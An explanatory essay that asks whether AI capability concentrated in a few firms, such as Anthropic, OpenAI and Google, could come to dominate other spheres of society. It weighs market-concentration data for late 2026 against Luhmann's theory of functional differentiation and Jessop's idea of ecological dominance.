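# Whether concentrated AI capability in one firm or sector shapes the wider economy and polity

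## What the question asks and how concentrated AI capability is

A few companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top places in public rankings of AI models, and they depend on a few chip makers and owners of very large data centres, including Google itself. Economists treat this as a question about markets, asking how many sellers there are and what buyers will pay. A wider question, which belongs as much to sociology and political theory as to economics, is how far an advantage in AI carries over into the rest of social life. For example, if one company had the best AI for five years, what else in society would it decide?

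A firm in which AI capability was concentrated would set the price of its own product, within limits, and might choose which customers got the newest model first. It is far less obvious whether the firm would also decide which banks fail, which bills pass, how judges rule or which theories scientists accept.

### Firm, industry and sphere

People who expect AI to become the ruling "sector" can mean a firm, an industry or a sphere. A firm is an organisation, such as Anthropic, with staff, a budget and a chief executive who can give orders. An industry is a part of the economy made up of firms in related lines of business. The AI sector is an industry that includes the firms developing the most capable models and the chip makers and cloud companies they depend on. A sphere is a much larger area of social life with its own function and standard of success, such as the economy, politics, law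 or science.

The difference matters because nobody runs a sphere such as the economy, so "the economy controls politics" cannot mean control in the same sense as "this company controls its suppliers". A firm acts in several spheres without being one itself. An AI company, for example, sells a product, signs contracts, publishes research and lobbies legislators. A firm could also control its industry completely while the industry stayed too small to matter to the rest of society. To decide what happens in society, the firm with the best model would have to control its industry, the industry would have to steer the economy, and the economy would have to steer everything else. Otherwise the firm would need a more direct route, such as a government that cannot function without it.

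### What exactly concentrates

Capability, revenue, market value and compute can each be concentrated in different firms. Capability is what a firm's best models can do, revenue is what customers pay for them, market value is what investors expect the firm to earn, and compute is the stock of chips and data centres that trains and runs the models. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, pointed out that Meta's Llama earned no revenue because Meta gave it away. A capable model can therefore be missing from a table of market shares.

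Anthropic is the opposite case. It has a lot of everything except its own data centres on the scale of the cloud companies'. Its annualised revenue was above $65 billion by August 2026, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reported that in September the research firm RedMonk wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had to keep growing to justify valuations of nearly $1 trillion. But market value is a poor measure of capability. In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, far more than any other AI laboratory with a valuation of its own. Yet Korinek and Vipra's figures for that autumn imply that a user comparing answers had only about a 58% chance of preferring OpenAI's best model to Anthropic's.

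The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Three equal firms would give about 3,333, a monopoly 10,000 and a hundred equal firms 100. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight. The merger guidelines that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

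The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of market shares, depends on what counts as a firm. Korinek and Vipra estimate that OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%, with the rest spread among other firms. Those three shares alone contribute 2,470 points. But Microsoft was selling products that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. If sales are grouped by whose technology was behind them, the two companies count as one supplier with 69%, and the total rises to 4,810.

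The index also measures concentration only at a single moment. A market in which three firms swap first place every month can score the same as one in which the same firm has led for a decade, and that difference is most of what matters for the five-year question. The index can't be computed directly for capability, because it is calculated from shares of a total, which test scores are not.

### The layers in late 2026

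Concentration has been most extreme in chips. Korinek and Vipra cite a Wells Fargo estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run most large models. That share alone gives the market a Herfindahl score above 9,600. The estimate is old and excludes other chips, such as those Google designs for itself. Still, in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described Nvidia's chips as the most coveted. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had reportedly postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips, while DeepSeek, also Chinese, was trying to move to Huawei chips.

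A few cloud companies build on a scale that almost nobody else can finance. In *The AI Regime*, a study of how the AI industry is organised, Moggi (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the services that control the infrastructure for training and running large models. Their owners, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, each have annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers can rent capacity from them, but frontier work takes large, sustained budgets and deep engineering skill, so being able to rent is not enough for a newcomer to enter.

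The lead in AI models shifted a lot in the autumn. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several evaluations into its Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close together at the top in January. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equally at 53 points, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task. Google no longer seemed to be competing for the lead. On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) had put Google's best model in tenth place.

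On 28 October Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. By 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the company's next model came third the following day with 61. The lead changed hands twice in October and November, and each of the three firms had held first place, alone or jointly, at some point since early September.

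A model's ranking depends partly on the tests used. Artificial Analysis revised its tests during the autumn, and the revision alone changed how models compared. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied in September but were eight points apart at the end of October. Public rankings may also miss part of what a firm can do, because developers keep some of their strongest systems out of general reach. Google opened Carbon first to people who defend computer networks, and OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.

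Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run and modify them, lag behind the leading proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo took 177. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open model at the level the closed frontier had reached half a year or more earlier. If the true figure lies between three and seven months, a five-year lead would be roughly nine to twenty times as long as the leaders' current lead over open-weight models.

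Applications, the products that other companies build on top of these models, are the most open layer. Which models they use depends on more than capability. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter is only one channel, and its users may be unusually price-conscious, so the estimate doesn't measure share of the world market. It does suggest that many businesses will choose a cheaper model over the best one.

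### Why AI development concentrates

Korinek and Vipra start from a developer's costs, which are very large for training a model, smaller for adapting it to each use, and comparatively small each time somebody uses it. If training costs F, serving one customer costs c and there are q customers, the average cost per customer is F/q + c. Suppose F is $1 billion and c is $10 (invented figures). The average is then $110 with 10 million customers and $20 with 100 million, so the smaller firm would lose money if it charged $20. The same model can also write code, check contracts and plan holidays, so the developer can spread the training cost over many markets. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year over some 15 years.

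Even firms with money must wait for compute, because chips are scarce and suppliers have long queues. Researchers prefer to work where the chips are, so the best-equipped firms also have an advantage in hiring. Moggi adds an argument from evolutionary economics, which studies how technologies and industries develop together. Developers have found that larger models with more data and compute perform better, so they all look for improvements by scaling up. The gains come from expanding model size, data and compute together, and a small investment may not reach the scale at which they appear. On this view, the direction of the technology produces concentration, and would do so even if every firm behaved well.

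A developer's lead may also widen as more people use its model. A better model attracts more users, whose data help improve the next one, and people used to one system are reluctant to switch. In *Neural Network Effects*, a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek describes a stronger feedback loop, in which a leading developer uses its AI to build the next generation of AI faster than rivals can. Of all these mechanisms, this one could most plausibly turn a lead of months into one of years.

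Ownership ties link the layers. Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, and Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Such ties can help a young company get compute, but they also allow a cloud owner to favour its partner and disadvantage the partner's rivals.

### What works against it

The record so far is evidence against a single permanent winner in AI. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months.

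This weakens Moggi's argument less than it might seem to, because the argument explains why few firms can compete at the frontier and does much less to explain why one of them should stay ahead. Moggi does expect early advantages to reinforce themselves, and Google's climb from tenth place to first in eight weeks seems to count against that. But Google designs chips, owns a cloud business and has its parent's money behind it. Its recovery is evidence that rank among the largest firms is unstable, but it is little evidence of whether an outsider could join them.

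Imitation gives outsiders their best chance. They can copy methods that others have already proved, or train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is known as distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories trail US ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 months without US work to imitate. The leaders and the US government can make imitation harder. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and the government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months. A firm that kept its best model to itself would leave rivals even less to copy.

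Prices have fallen too. In the week that Google took first place, OpenAI released a mid-tier model at half its predecessor's price, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra already saw something close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Buyers gain, but a price that covers only that cost never pays back a developer's fixed costs. Firms without another source of income may eventually have to merge or give up, which would leave fewer developers.

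At the end of 2026, AI capability is concentrated in a small group of firms, and none has held the lead for close to five years. The question of how concentrated capability affects the rest of society applies to this group as well as to any firm that later takes a lasting lead. It has two possible answers. Primacy means that the AI sector influences other parts of society more than they influence it, but they still decide by their own standards. Dominance means that the AI sector, or one firm in it, can decide what happens elsewhere because its standards or commands replace those of the people who used to decide.

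## Functional differentiation and the claim that no sector rules

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) argued that modern society is divided into spheres such as the economy, law and science, and that none of them can control the others. Sociologists call this division functional differentiation. If Luhmann was right, an AI company could become enormously rich and still be unable to decide how judges rule or which theorems mathematicians accept.

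### From the division of labour to Luhmann

The idea grew out of 18th-century writing on the division of labour. Adam Smith and Adam Ferguson described how workers specialise in different parts of a complicated task. Stichweh, in *The History and Systematics of Functional Differentiation in Sociology*, points out that this was a theory of occupations and nobody had yet applied it to society as a whole. Ferguson saw specialisation mainly as a danger, because people who each attend to one narrow thing may lose the ability to act together.

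In 1893 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that simple societies hold together because their members are alike, and modern ones because their members differ and so need one another. In the mid-20th century the American sociologist Talcott Parsons described societies as splitting into four subsystems, each with a basic function, with shared values keeping them together.

Luhmann, a lawyer and civil servant who studied with Parsons at Harvard in 1960–61, kept the subsystems but dropped the fixed list of four. He also relied much less on shared values. According to Holmes and Larmore's *Translators' Introduction* to a collection of his essays, he thought Parsons had overestimated how far modern people agree on values and how far they need to. For example, two neighbours can have opposite ideas of a good life and still accept that a court will decide which of them is in the right in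 a dispute.

Luhmann's spheres can form from traditions that had never belonged together, as well as by splitting off from an older whole. Stichweh's example is sport, which formed in the 19th century from professional boxing and wrestling, gymnastics, and aristocratic racing and hunting. Stichweh counts more than ten spheres today, including religion, education, health care and the mass media.

### Codes, closure and coupling

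Each sphere has a code, a pair of opposites people use to settle its questions. In law the pair is legal or illegal, in science true or false, and in the economy payment or non-payment. In politics it is having power or not having it, which in a democracy means being in government or in opposition. The answers are independent, so a drug can work, be illegal to sell and make its seller rich.

A code gives two possible answers but no way of choosing between them. Judges choose by using statutes and precedents, and scientists by using theories and methods. Luhmann called these criteria programmes. Outsiders can change a programme without changing the code. Parliaments rewrite statutes every year, for example, and judges still decide whether conduct is legal, but under new rules. Politics can therefore greatly affect law without any minister deciding a case.

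Luhmann's spheres consist of communications, such as judgments, payments and scientific papers, rather than of people. Each communication connects to earlier ones of the same kind, as a judgment cites older judgments. Operational closure means that only a sphere's own operations can produce its communications. Anyone who wants to change the law has to use legal means, either by bringing a case or by persuading a parliament to pass a statute.

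Outside events can still disturb a closed sphere, but the result depends on how the sphere works. Luhmann called these disturbances irritations. Stichweh gives the example of a government that cuts research funding. The government can foresee that scientists will have less money, but not how the cut will change their thinking.

Structural coupling is a lasting link through which two spheres affect each other while each keeps its own code. Taxation links politics and the economy in this way, and constitutions link politics and law. *Ghost in the Machine* (Wansleben 2016), a study of Luhmann's theory of the state, explains that politicians used constitutions to bind themselves, and so gave law the role of guarding the boundary between politics and the rest of society.

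A single event can also belong briefly to several spheres. In a chapter that the blogger michaelgheller excerpts as *Niklas Luhmann, Differentiation, in Theory of Society*, Luhmann gives the example of a government presenting its budget to parliament, which is an event in politics, law, the media and the economy at once. Afterwards each sphere deals with it differently. Lawyers have a bill to work on, journalists have a story, and investors have news that may move prices.

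Luhmann (1997), in *Globalization or World Society*, argued that spheres of society become more independent and more dependent on each other at the same time. Each does only its own kind of work, so all the others suffer if it stops. A banking collapse can wreck a government's plans, but this doesn't mean bankers govern.

### The argument that no sphere can rule

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

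1. Function is the main line along which modern society divides.
2. Each sphere has its own code, and people settle its questions by that code.
3. No sphere can do another's work or make its decisions for it.
4. Therefore no sphere can steer society as a whole.

The claim that society divides mainly by function is a historical one. *Unlocking Luhmann*, a guide to his concepts, lists three other forms that societies have taken: similar units such as clans or villages, a centre with a periphery, and ranked strata. In a ranked society, a nobleman stood above a peasant in court, in church and at the market, whereas today a billionaire can lose a lawsuit to a tenant. Stichweh adds that the world has centres for particular spheres but no single centre for all of them.

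Stichweh's *Niklas Luhmann* calls functional differentiation the theory's central empirical hypothesis, but the research behind it is thin. Roth and Schütz (2016), in *ten systems*, complain that scientists have studied the process of differentiation poorly and that many writers just pick one sphere and declare that it rules society. Luhmann saw that disadvantages can carry over from one sphere to another. He wrote that people without identity papers, schooling or regular work often can't go to court or call the police, and that one exclusion serves as an excuse for the next.

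The premise about codes is partly true by definition, because Luhmann defined law as the communication that uses the distinction between legal and illegal. It still takes evidence to show that real courts keep to that distinction and don't accept "she is richer" as a reason in a judgment.

The premise that no sphere can stand in for another also combines a claim that can be tested with one that can become true by definition. The first is that one sphere's output can't replace another's. Stichweh notes that more prayer or more court rulings can't make up for a shortage of money, and anybody can check that against cases. The second is that one sphere can't make another's decisions. If a judge takes a bribe and rules for the person who paid, a defender of the theory can reply that this was a payment and never really a legal decision. No amount of bribery could then count against the premise.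 To be testable, the second claim has to mean that outsiders who try to dictate decisions in another sphere mostly fail, or have to give up a lot to succeed.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. Even if finance ministers can't make firms' investment decisions, they can change taxes, and if firms respond predictably, the ministers are steering investment. To rule this out, Luhmann also has to assume that nobody can predict the effects of intervening in another sphere well enough to aim at a result. He did believe something like this, because he thought nobody could calculate causes and effects for the whole of a society "without top and without centre". But this is an empirical claim, and by far the easiest part of the argument to attack.

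Even if the argument works, the spheres need not be equally influential. Holmes and Larmore note that Luhmann never suggested government had become less extensive or less powerful than in earlier societies. In his 1980 *Author's Preface* to the same collection, Luhmann rejected definitions of the whole of society as capitalist or technocratic, but elsewhere he allowed that one sphere might lead the others.

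### What money paid for in the Riemann proof

A recent case from mathematics shows the difference between paying for a search and deciding its result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

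The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician outside the company, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that separate computer checks had confirmed both the proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November.

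Money paid for the chips, the salaries and the training of the model, and somebody without it could hardly have searched in the same way, but it did not affect how the proof was checked. Lean applies the same logical rules to every file, so the same 17 million lines would have passed if a student with no funding had posted them, and one wrong step would have made the proof fail even if Anthropic had spent ten times as much. In Luhmann's terms, funding coupled the economy to mathematics, but the code of true or false still decided whether the proof passed.

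Mathematics is an unusually easy case for Luhmann's theory, because checking a proof in Lean takes much less work than finding one. Repeating a large clinical trial may cost as much as the original, so money has more influence over which claims are checked in medicine. Even in mathematics, whoever pays for the search for a proof can choose the problem. If a few companies paid for most searches, they would have a lot of influence over what mathematicians learned first. That influence is compatible with the theory, because it would not let a company make a false theorem true.

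### Where an AI company fits

Luhmann also distinguished organisations from spheres. An organisation has members and rules for joining and leaving, and it works by making decisions. An AI company is an organisation in this sense. AI has no code of its own; people judge a model's output by whether it is true, legal or worth paying for.

An AI company takes part in the economy, science, law and politics at once. Its chief executive can order the staff to sell, publish, sue or lobby, because employees who refuse may lose their jobs. But judges and customers don't work for the company, so the chief executive has to offer them something that counts in their own spheres, such as a legal argument in court or a good price in the market.

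Functional differentiation does limit what a firm can command, but the limit is weaker for a firm that supplies something everyone else needs. Luhmann's argument is about spheres, and it leaves open whether one organisation could gain power over courts, banks and ministries at the same time because they all depended on its product.

### Whether governments can steer the economy

Luhmann scorned political steering, which Mayntz, in *Steering*, defines as a deliberate political attempt to guide society or parts of it. He compared economic policy to a rain dance. In *Politische Steuerung*, a lecture given on receiving a prize in Luhmann's memory, Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) replied that steering does happen. They quoted an old Baptist who said "Believe in it? Man, I've seen it done!" when asked whether he believed in infant baptism.

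Mayntz and Scharpf had seen that policy made a difference. During the 1970s, when many countries had high unemployment and high inflation together, some governments kept almost everyone in work and prices fairly stable, while others failed badly. Austria, Sweden and Germany did especially well. The list of successes changed in each later decade, so Mayntz and Scharpf don't think there is a reliable recipe. Scharpf (2004), in the spoken version of *Politische Steuerung*, compared steering to a sailing regatta in which boats with uncertain compasses try to hold a rough course through changing weather. Some are wrecked, but in his comparison a yacht with a crew is still very different from a drifting raft.

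Mayntz and Scharpf agree that steering has become harder, but they blame political decisions more than closure between spheres. For decades after the Second World War, governments controlled the movement of capital across borders and lowered tariffs only gradually. Investors were largely confined to their own country, so its government could determine the minimum return they would accept after tax. Once governments removed the controls, investors and firms could go elsewhere, and a government that wanted jobs had to offer attractive conditions.

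The longer history also fits poorly with the idea that closure has grown steadily. Foreign trade and investment peaked just before the First World War, fell sharply when governments raised barriers in the 1930s, and did not return to their earlier level until the end of the 1980s.

Ideas also passed from economics into politics more directly than the term "irritation" suggests. Economists who had turned against government intervention argued their case in the press and sometimes to ministers themselves, and people who shared their views moved into finance ministries and central banks.

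A follower of Luhmann can reasonably answer that Mayntz and Scharpf concede their findings have moved towards Luhmann's view, since national politics has lost some of its power to steer and international bodies haven't made up for the loss. The successful governments also worked largely through taxes, laws and interest rates. Firms responded to these as firms, so the governments didn't need to replace the code of payment with commands.

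But this answer saves the theory by weakening it, since one sphere can now steer another, though only by changing the conditions under which people there make decisions. A very rich sector might achieve a great deal that way. More recently, Mölders (2021) argued in *Irritation Design* that steering is still a workable idea under certain conditions. If Mayntz and Scharpf are right, how much influence an AI company gains from its economic weight will depend a lot on the rules that governments choose for its markets.

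### Money and power outside their own spheres

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who debated Luhmann in a 1971 book, raised a different problem a decade later in *The Theory of Communicative Action*. He argued that in the economy and state administration, money and power coordinate people without requiring them to agree on anything. In what he called the lifeworld, which includes family life, upbringing and public debate, people coordinate by talking and giving reasons. Habermas thought that money and power could spread into the lifeworld and replace this reasoning, a process he called colonisation. One of his examples was welfare law, which can turn a family's troubles into a claim that an office settles with a payment.

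If the economy colonises what Habermas called the lifeworld, which includes family life, that counts against the idea that each area of life keeps its own standards. It doesn't by itself show that the economy rules society. The lifeworld isn't one of Luhmann's spheres, so the economy could colonise family life without controlling courts or laboratories. Habermas also argued that both money and power colonise the lifeworld, and he didn't claim that either had taken control of the other.

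Luhmann's side can add that people call a bought verdict corrupt, which they could hardly do if they had stopped expecting judges to decide by law. This reply works as long as bought verdicts are exceptions that the people involved try to hide. If judges sold verdicts openly and lawyers thought nothing of it, payment would have replaced the legal code in practice, whatever the courts called their decisions. Habermas's objection matters here mainly because it describes how that could happen gradually, without anybody taking command.

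### Whether anything could refute the theory

Some critics think Luhmann described an ideal and protected it from evidence. His followers can call it closure when judges defy a government, and corruption or a relapse into an older form of society when judges give in. Hagen (2001), in *Socialist society and functional differentiation*, adds that Luhmann came close to explaining differentiation by its benefits without showing how the benefits brought it about.

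Hagen also sees a contradiction in describing society as a whole while claiming that nobody inside it can represent the whole. This objection seems less serious here, since a sociologist can describe society without being able to run it.

State socialism is the nearest thing to a test of the claim that no sector rules. Communist parties tried to apply a single standard everywhere. Hagen describes how they came to treat economic, scientific, legal and even family problems as questions of whether somebody served the revolution or its enemies. Luhmann held that any attempt at such control leads to stagnation, the use of force, dwindling acceptance and finally breakdown. The end of the Soviet Union fits that well. But the Soviet Union lasted about seventy years, and for much of that time one organisation decided a great deal of what happened in factories, courts and universities. That is hard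 to reconcile with the claim that no sphere or organisation can decide what happens in the others.

Hagen's other cases support the same conclusion. Germany and the Nordic welfare states coordinated their spheres through politics rather successfully for a considerable time. The spheres' independence also depends partly on institutions that politicians can weaken. Wansleben reads Luhmann as treating constitutions and basic rights as safeguards for the boundaries between spheres. The evidence supports a more modest theory, that full control of every sphere from one place is difficult, takes many resources, and is hard to sustain.

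The modest theory would be in doubt if judges regularly ruled for whoever paid them and the legal profession accepted this as law, or if scientists adopted results because a funder wanted them to, even though the results had failed independent checks. The strongest evidence against it would be an organisation that decided outcomes in several spheres for decades and usually got what it aimed for, without the stagnation and force that Luhmann expected. He also thought a return to a society of ranks was likely only after a large catastrophe, so a slow return in peaceful and prosperous times would count against him too.

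## The difference between primacy and dominance

One sphere of society can lead the others without ruling them. Luhmann's argument, if it works, shows only that no sphere can rule the others, so anyone who applies it to AI companies needs separate words for leading and ruling. "Primacy" and "dominance" are the obvious choices, but authors differ in how they use both words.

Bob Jessop, a British sociologist who combines Marx with Luhmann, uses "ecological dominance" to mean leadership that stops short of control. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer uses "dominance" for the power of one good, such as money, to bring its owner many others. German sociologists mostly write of a *Primat*, or primacy, and Luhmann meant at least three things by it. In *Die Ökonomisierung des Rechts*, a study of how economic thinking spreads into law, Elmauer (2021) treats primacy and ecological dominance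 as the same thing. One of the book's epigraphs is the French thinker Edgar Morin's remark that ecological dominance does not mean domination.

### Three kinds of primacy in Luhmann

A way of dividing society can have primacy. Luhmann argued in *Zur Innendifferenzierung des Gesellschaftssystems*, an extract from a 1975 book manuscript, that a society can't divide mainly by rank and mainly by function at the same time. Ranks survive in modern society, and higher-ranking families still use universities and museums more, but rank is no longer the main principle of division. Members of an old upper class, he wrote, could hear about the church, a company merger and a change in interest rates in one conversation, because people of equal rank could talk about anything. He thought that in his own time a post in a large organisation gave such access more than birth did.

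Luhmann's editors, in their summary of the extract, use "primacy" in another sense, to mean that each sphere puts one function ahead of all others. Judges put law first, for example, and scientists put knowledge first. Each sphere therefore has its own primacy, and none of these primacies places one sphere above another.

Only the remaining sense is about one sphere leading the rest. Jessop (2000), in *The Crisis of the National Spatio-Temporal Fix and the Ecological Dominance*, reports a suggestion from Luhmann's writings of 1974 and 1981 that the sphere with the most organised complexity and flexibility will tend to dominate society, because it affects the other spheres' performance more than they affect its own. Luhmann (2017), in *Systemtheorie der Gesellschaft*, the full manuscript of 1975, described how people had once identified society with politics and later with the economy, and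 wrote of the economy's new primacy. He argues in the extract that spheres have unequal chances because power, money and scientific truth turned out to be good at supporting very complex systems of communication, whereas education never developed a comparable medium of its own.

Elmauer adds another reason, based on two kinds of expectation. People revise cognitive expectations that turn out wrong, as an engineer corrects a forecast, but they keep normative ones, as pedestrians still expect drivers to stop at red lights after one has driven through. Spheres that rely mostly on cognitive expectations can adapt, and Elmauer thinks this is why the economy, science and technology have formed the most links with other spheres. On this account, technology was a candidate for leadership well before large AI models existed.

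Luhmann refused in 1980 to define society by any one sphere, but this need not contradict this earlier view. Elmauer calls the primacy of the economy quantitative, because more dependence and traffic run through it than through other spheres. He calls the primacy of functional differentiation, the division into spheres, qualitative because it concerns how society is organised. The economy could have far more links than any other sphere while judges still decided cases by law. Elmauer also warns that a very expansive economy can undermine the division into spheres, so the two kinds of primacy are compatible but not independent.

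In *Theory of Society* (1997), Luhmann gave a different reason for a sphere to lead. The sphere with the highest rate of failure dominates, he wrote, because no other sphere can make up for what it stops supplying and all the others have to adjust. An earlier version of the idea appears in the 1975 extract, where he observed that people can specify what a sphere supplies but not what will follow if the supply fails.

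During the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, for example, many governments closed schools, shops and courts, largely because they feared that hospitals would run out of beds. Health care is neither the richest nor the most flexible sphere, yet for some months its possible failure changed how all the others operated. Hospital managers didn't gain control of schools, however. Failure of this kind can give a sphere enormous influence without giving anybody in it the power to choose the outcome, so Luhmann's "dominates" does not mean "rules". His two reasons can also pick out different spheres, since a very flexible sphere should be good at avoiding failure.

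### Jessop's ecological dominance

Jessop developed the idea of a leading sphere furthest. He took "ecological dominance" from biology, where it describes a species with an overriding influence on the others in its community. In *Capitalism and the Capitalist Type of State*, he describes it in society as one system's capacity to imprint its logic of development on the others far more than they can imprint theirs on it. The influence always passes through the other systems' own ways of working. For example, officials planning a budget consider how the money markets will react, because the state's revenue depends partly on those markets. Investors consider what the government will do, because it affects their profits. Both sides decide in their own terms, but if the officials have to adapt much more than the investors do, the economy is ecologically dominant over politics.

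Jessop wanted the concept to replace an older Marxist doctrine, that the economy determines everything else "in the last instance". The doctrine allows that law, religion and politics matter a great deal from day to day, as long as the economy settles the outcome in the end. Jessop thinks this is incoherent, because to be the final cause, the economy would have to reproduce itself without outside help, and it can't. Firms need families and schools to bring up workers, and courts and police to protect property. Since the economy depends on these institutions, they shape it in turn, and no cause is final. Jessop says the same objection applies even more strongly to the claim that technology determines society.

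Ecological dominance comes in degrees, differs from one relationship to another, and depends on history. An economy might greatly influence universities but have little effect on monasteries. Jessop argues that economies before capitalism could not have been ecologically dominant, because they were too embedded in other social relations to have a logic of their own. Globalisation later strengthened the economy's position by making it easier for capital to leave any one country. He regards politics as the economy's most serious rival, since the state secures conditions that business needs and must also hold a divided society together.

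The economy can also become subordinate to another sphere, as in Jessop's example of the war economy. During the two world wars, states subordinated production to military needs because winning or surviving the war had become the most pressing problem for every sphere, including the economy. The national security states of the Cold War, such as Taiwan and South Korea, did something similar. Jessop expects profit-seeking to reassert itself after such an emergency, though the emergency may have lasting effects. Jessop's *Social Imaginaries, Structuration, Learning, and Collibration* later compared spheres as "problem-makers and problem-takers". The leading sphere creates most of the problems to which others must adapt, and which sphere leads can change from one period to another.

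Jessop's account is much more plausible than the doctrine it replaces, but harder to refute, because almost any history fits the claim that the economy leads except when something else does. His account therefore depends heavily on the five capacities that he says make a system likely to lead.

### The five capacities and the AI sector

Jessop meant the capacities to apply to whole spheres such as the economy. The AI sector is an industry, with no code of its own, so applying the capacities to it stretches his theory. They are still worth applying because they give reasons to expect influence that don't depend on how impressive the technology looks.

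One capacity is internal complexity, which gives a system several ways of reaching the same result. The market economy has a great deal of it, since many firms can supply most goods and will start doing so when prices make it worthwhile. In the AI sector, customers can switch between models fairly easily, and one developer's failure would not leave them without a model. Developers have far fewer alternatives among their own suppliers. Most developers of large models have depended on Nvidia's chips, and a long interruption in that supply would affect nearly all of them at once.

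A leading system should also be able to survive shocks by reorganising itself. There is little evidence on whether AI can do this, because no shock has yet hit the whole sector. A chip shortage led Zhipu AI to postpone releases. DeepSeek is trying to reorganise by moving towards Huawei chips, but the outcome is not yet known.

The AI sector is strongest in what Jessop calls stretching and compressing operations in time and space. A developer can train a model once and then serve customers on several continents within seconds. But Jessop points out that capital moves easily as money and much less easily once invested in particular things in particular places. A firm can copy a model's parameters to another country in an afternoon, but it can't move a data centre, and the local government can tax the centre, inspect it or refuse it electricity.

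Leading systems can also push their problems onto others or into the future. Investors already value Anthropic and OpenAI on expected growth, which postpones the question of whether the spending will be profitable. AI developers can shift work onto others too, as when a model lets somebody write a report in five minutes that takes the reader an hour to check.

The final capacity of a leading system, and the hardest to judge, is getting people elsewhere to regard its operations as vital to society, so that they adjust more or less willingly. The US government restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips partly because it regards AI as vital to national strength. The restrictions are, in a sense, a recognition of AI's importance, but they cost the chip makers sales. An industry that persuades a state of its importance may get subsidies or tighter control.

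On these five counts, the AI sector looks strong in reach and less certain in the rest. The economy as a whole does better on the first two, because it could survive the collapse of any single industry, probably including AI. For now, AI seems more likely to strengthen the economy's lead over other spheres than to shift that lead from the economy to the AI sector.

### Whether the need for money gives the economy primacy

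The German sociologist Uwe Schimank gives a simpler reason for thinking that the economy leads. *Primat der funktionalen Differenzierung oder Primat der Ökonomie?* (Sparsam, 2016) summarises his argument that every sphere needs money and that only firms can cover their own costs. Firms also support the rest of society through taxes. The economy therefore puts pressure on everyone else, at first to keep costs down. In extreme cases, profit-seeking replaces an organisation's previous purpose. A theatre that watches its costs can still choose the plays it thinks best, but one that puts profit first stages only what sells.

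Schimank nevertheless wants sociologists to start from functional differentiation. He argues that modern people first experience society as a set of partial roles, such as voter, patient, pupil and customer. Sparsam agrees with most of this but thinks the theory should start from the economy instead, if the economy has so much influence on everything else. People can stay out of most other spheres, but someone who gives up using money drops out of society almost completely. Schimank had called capitalism a "birth defect" of functional differentiation, whereas Sparsam suggests that capitalism helped bring it about.

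They also disagree about growth. Schimank traces the drive for economic growth partly to a modern culture of progress. Sparsam replies that the drive is already present in money, because it is always possible to have more of it. Stories about growth then give this drive a meaning that people can act on. But Sparsam doesn't want to derive all of social life from the economy. Culture and social structure have some autonomy, and researchers have to find out how much in each case.

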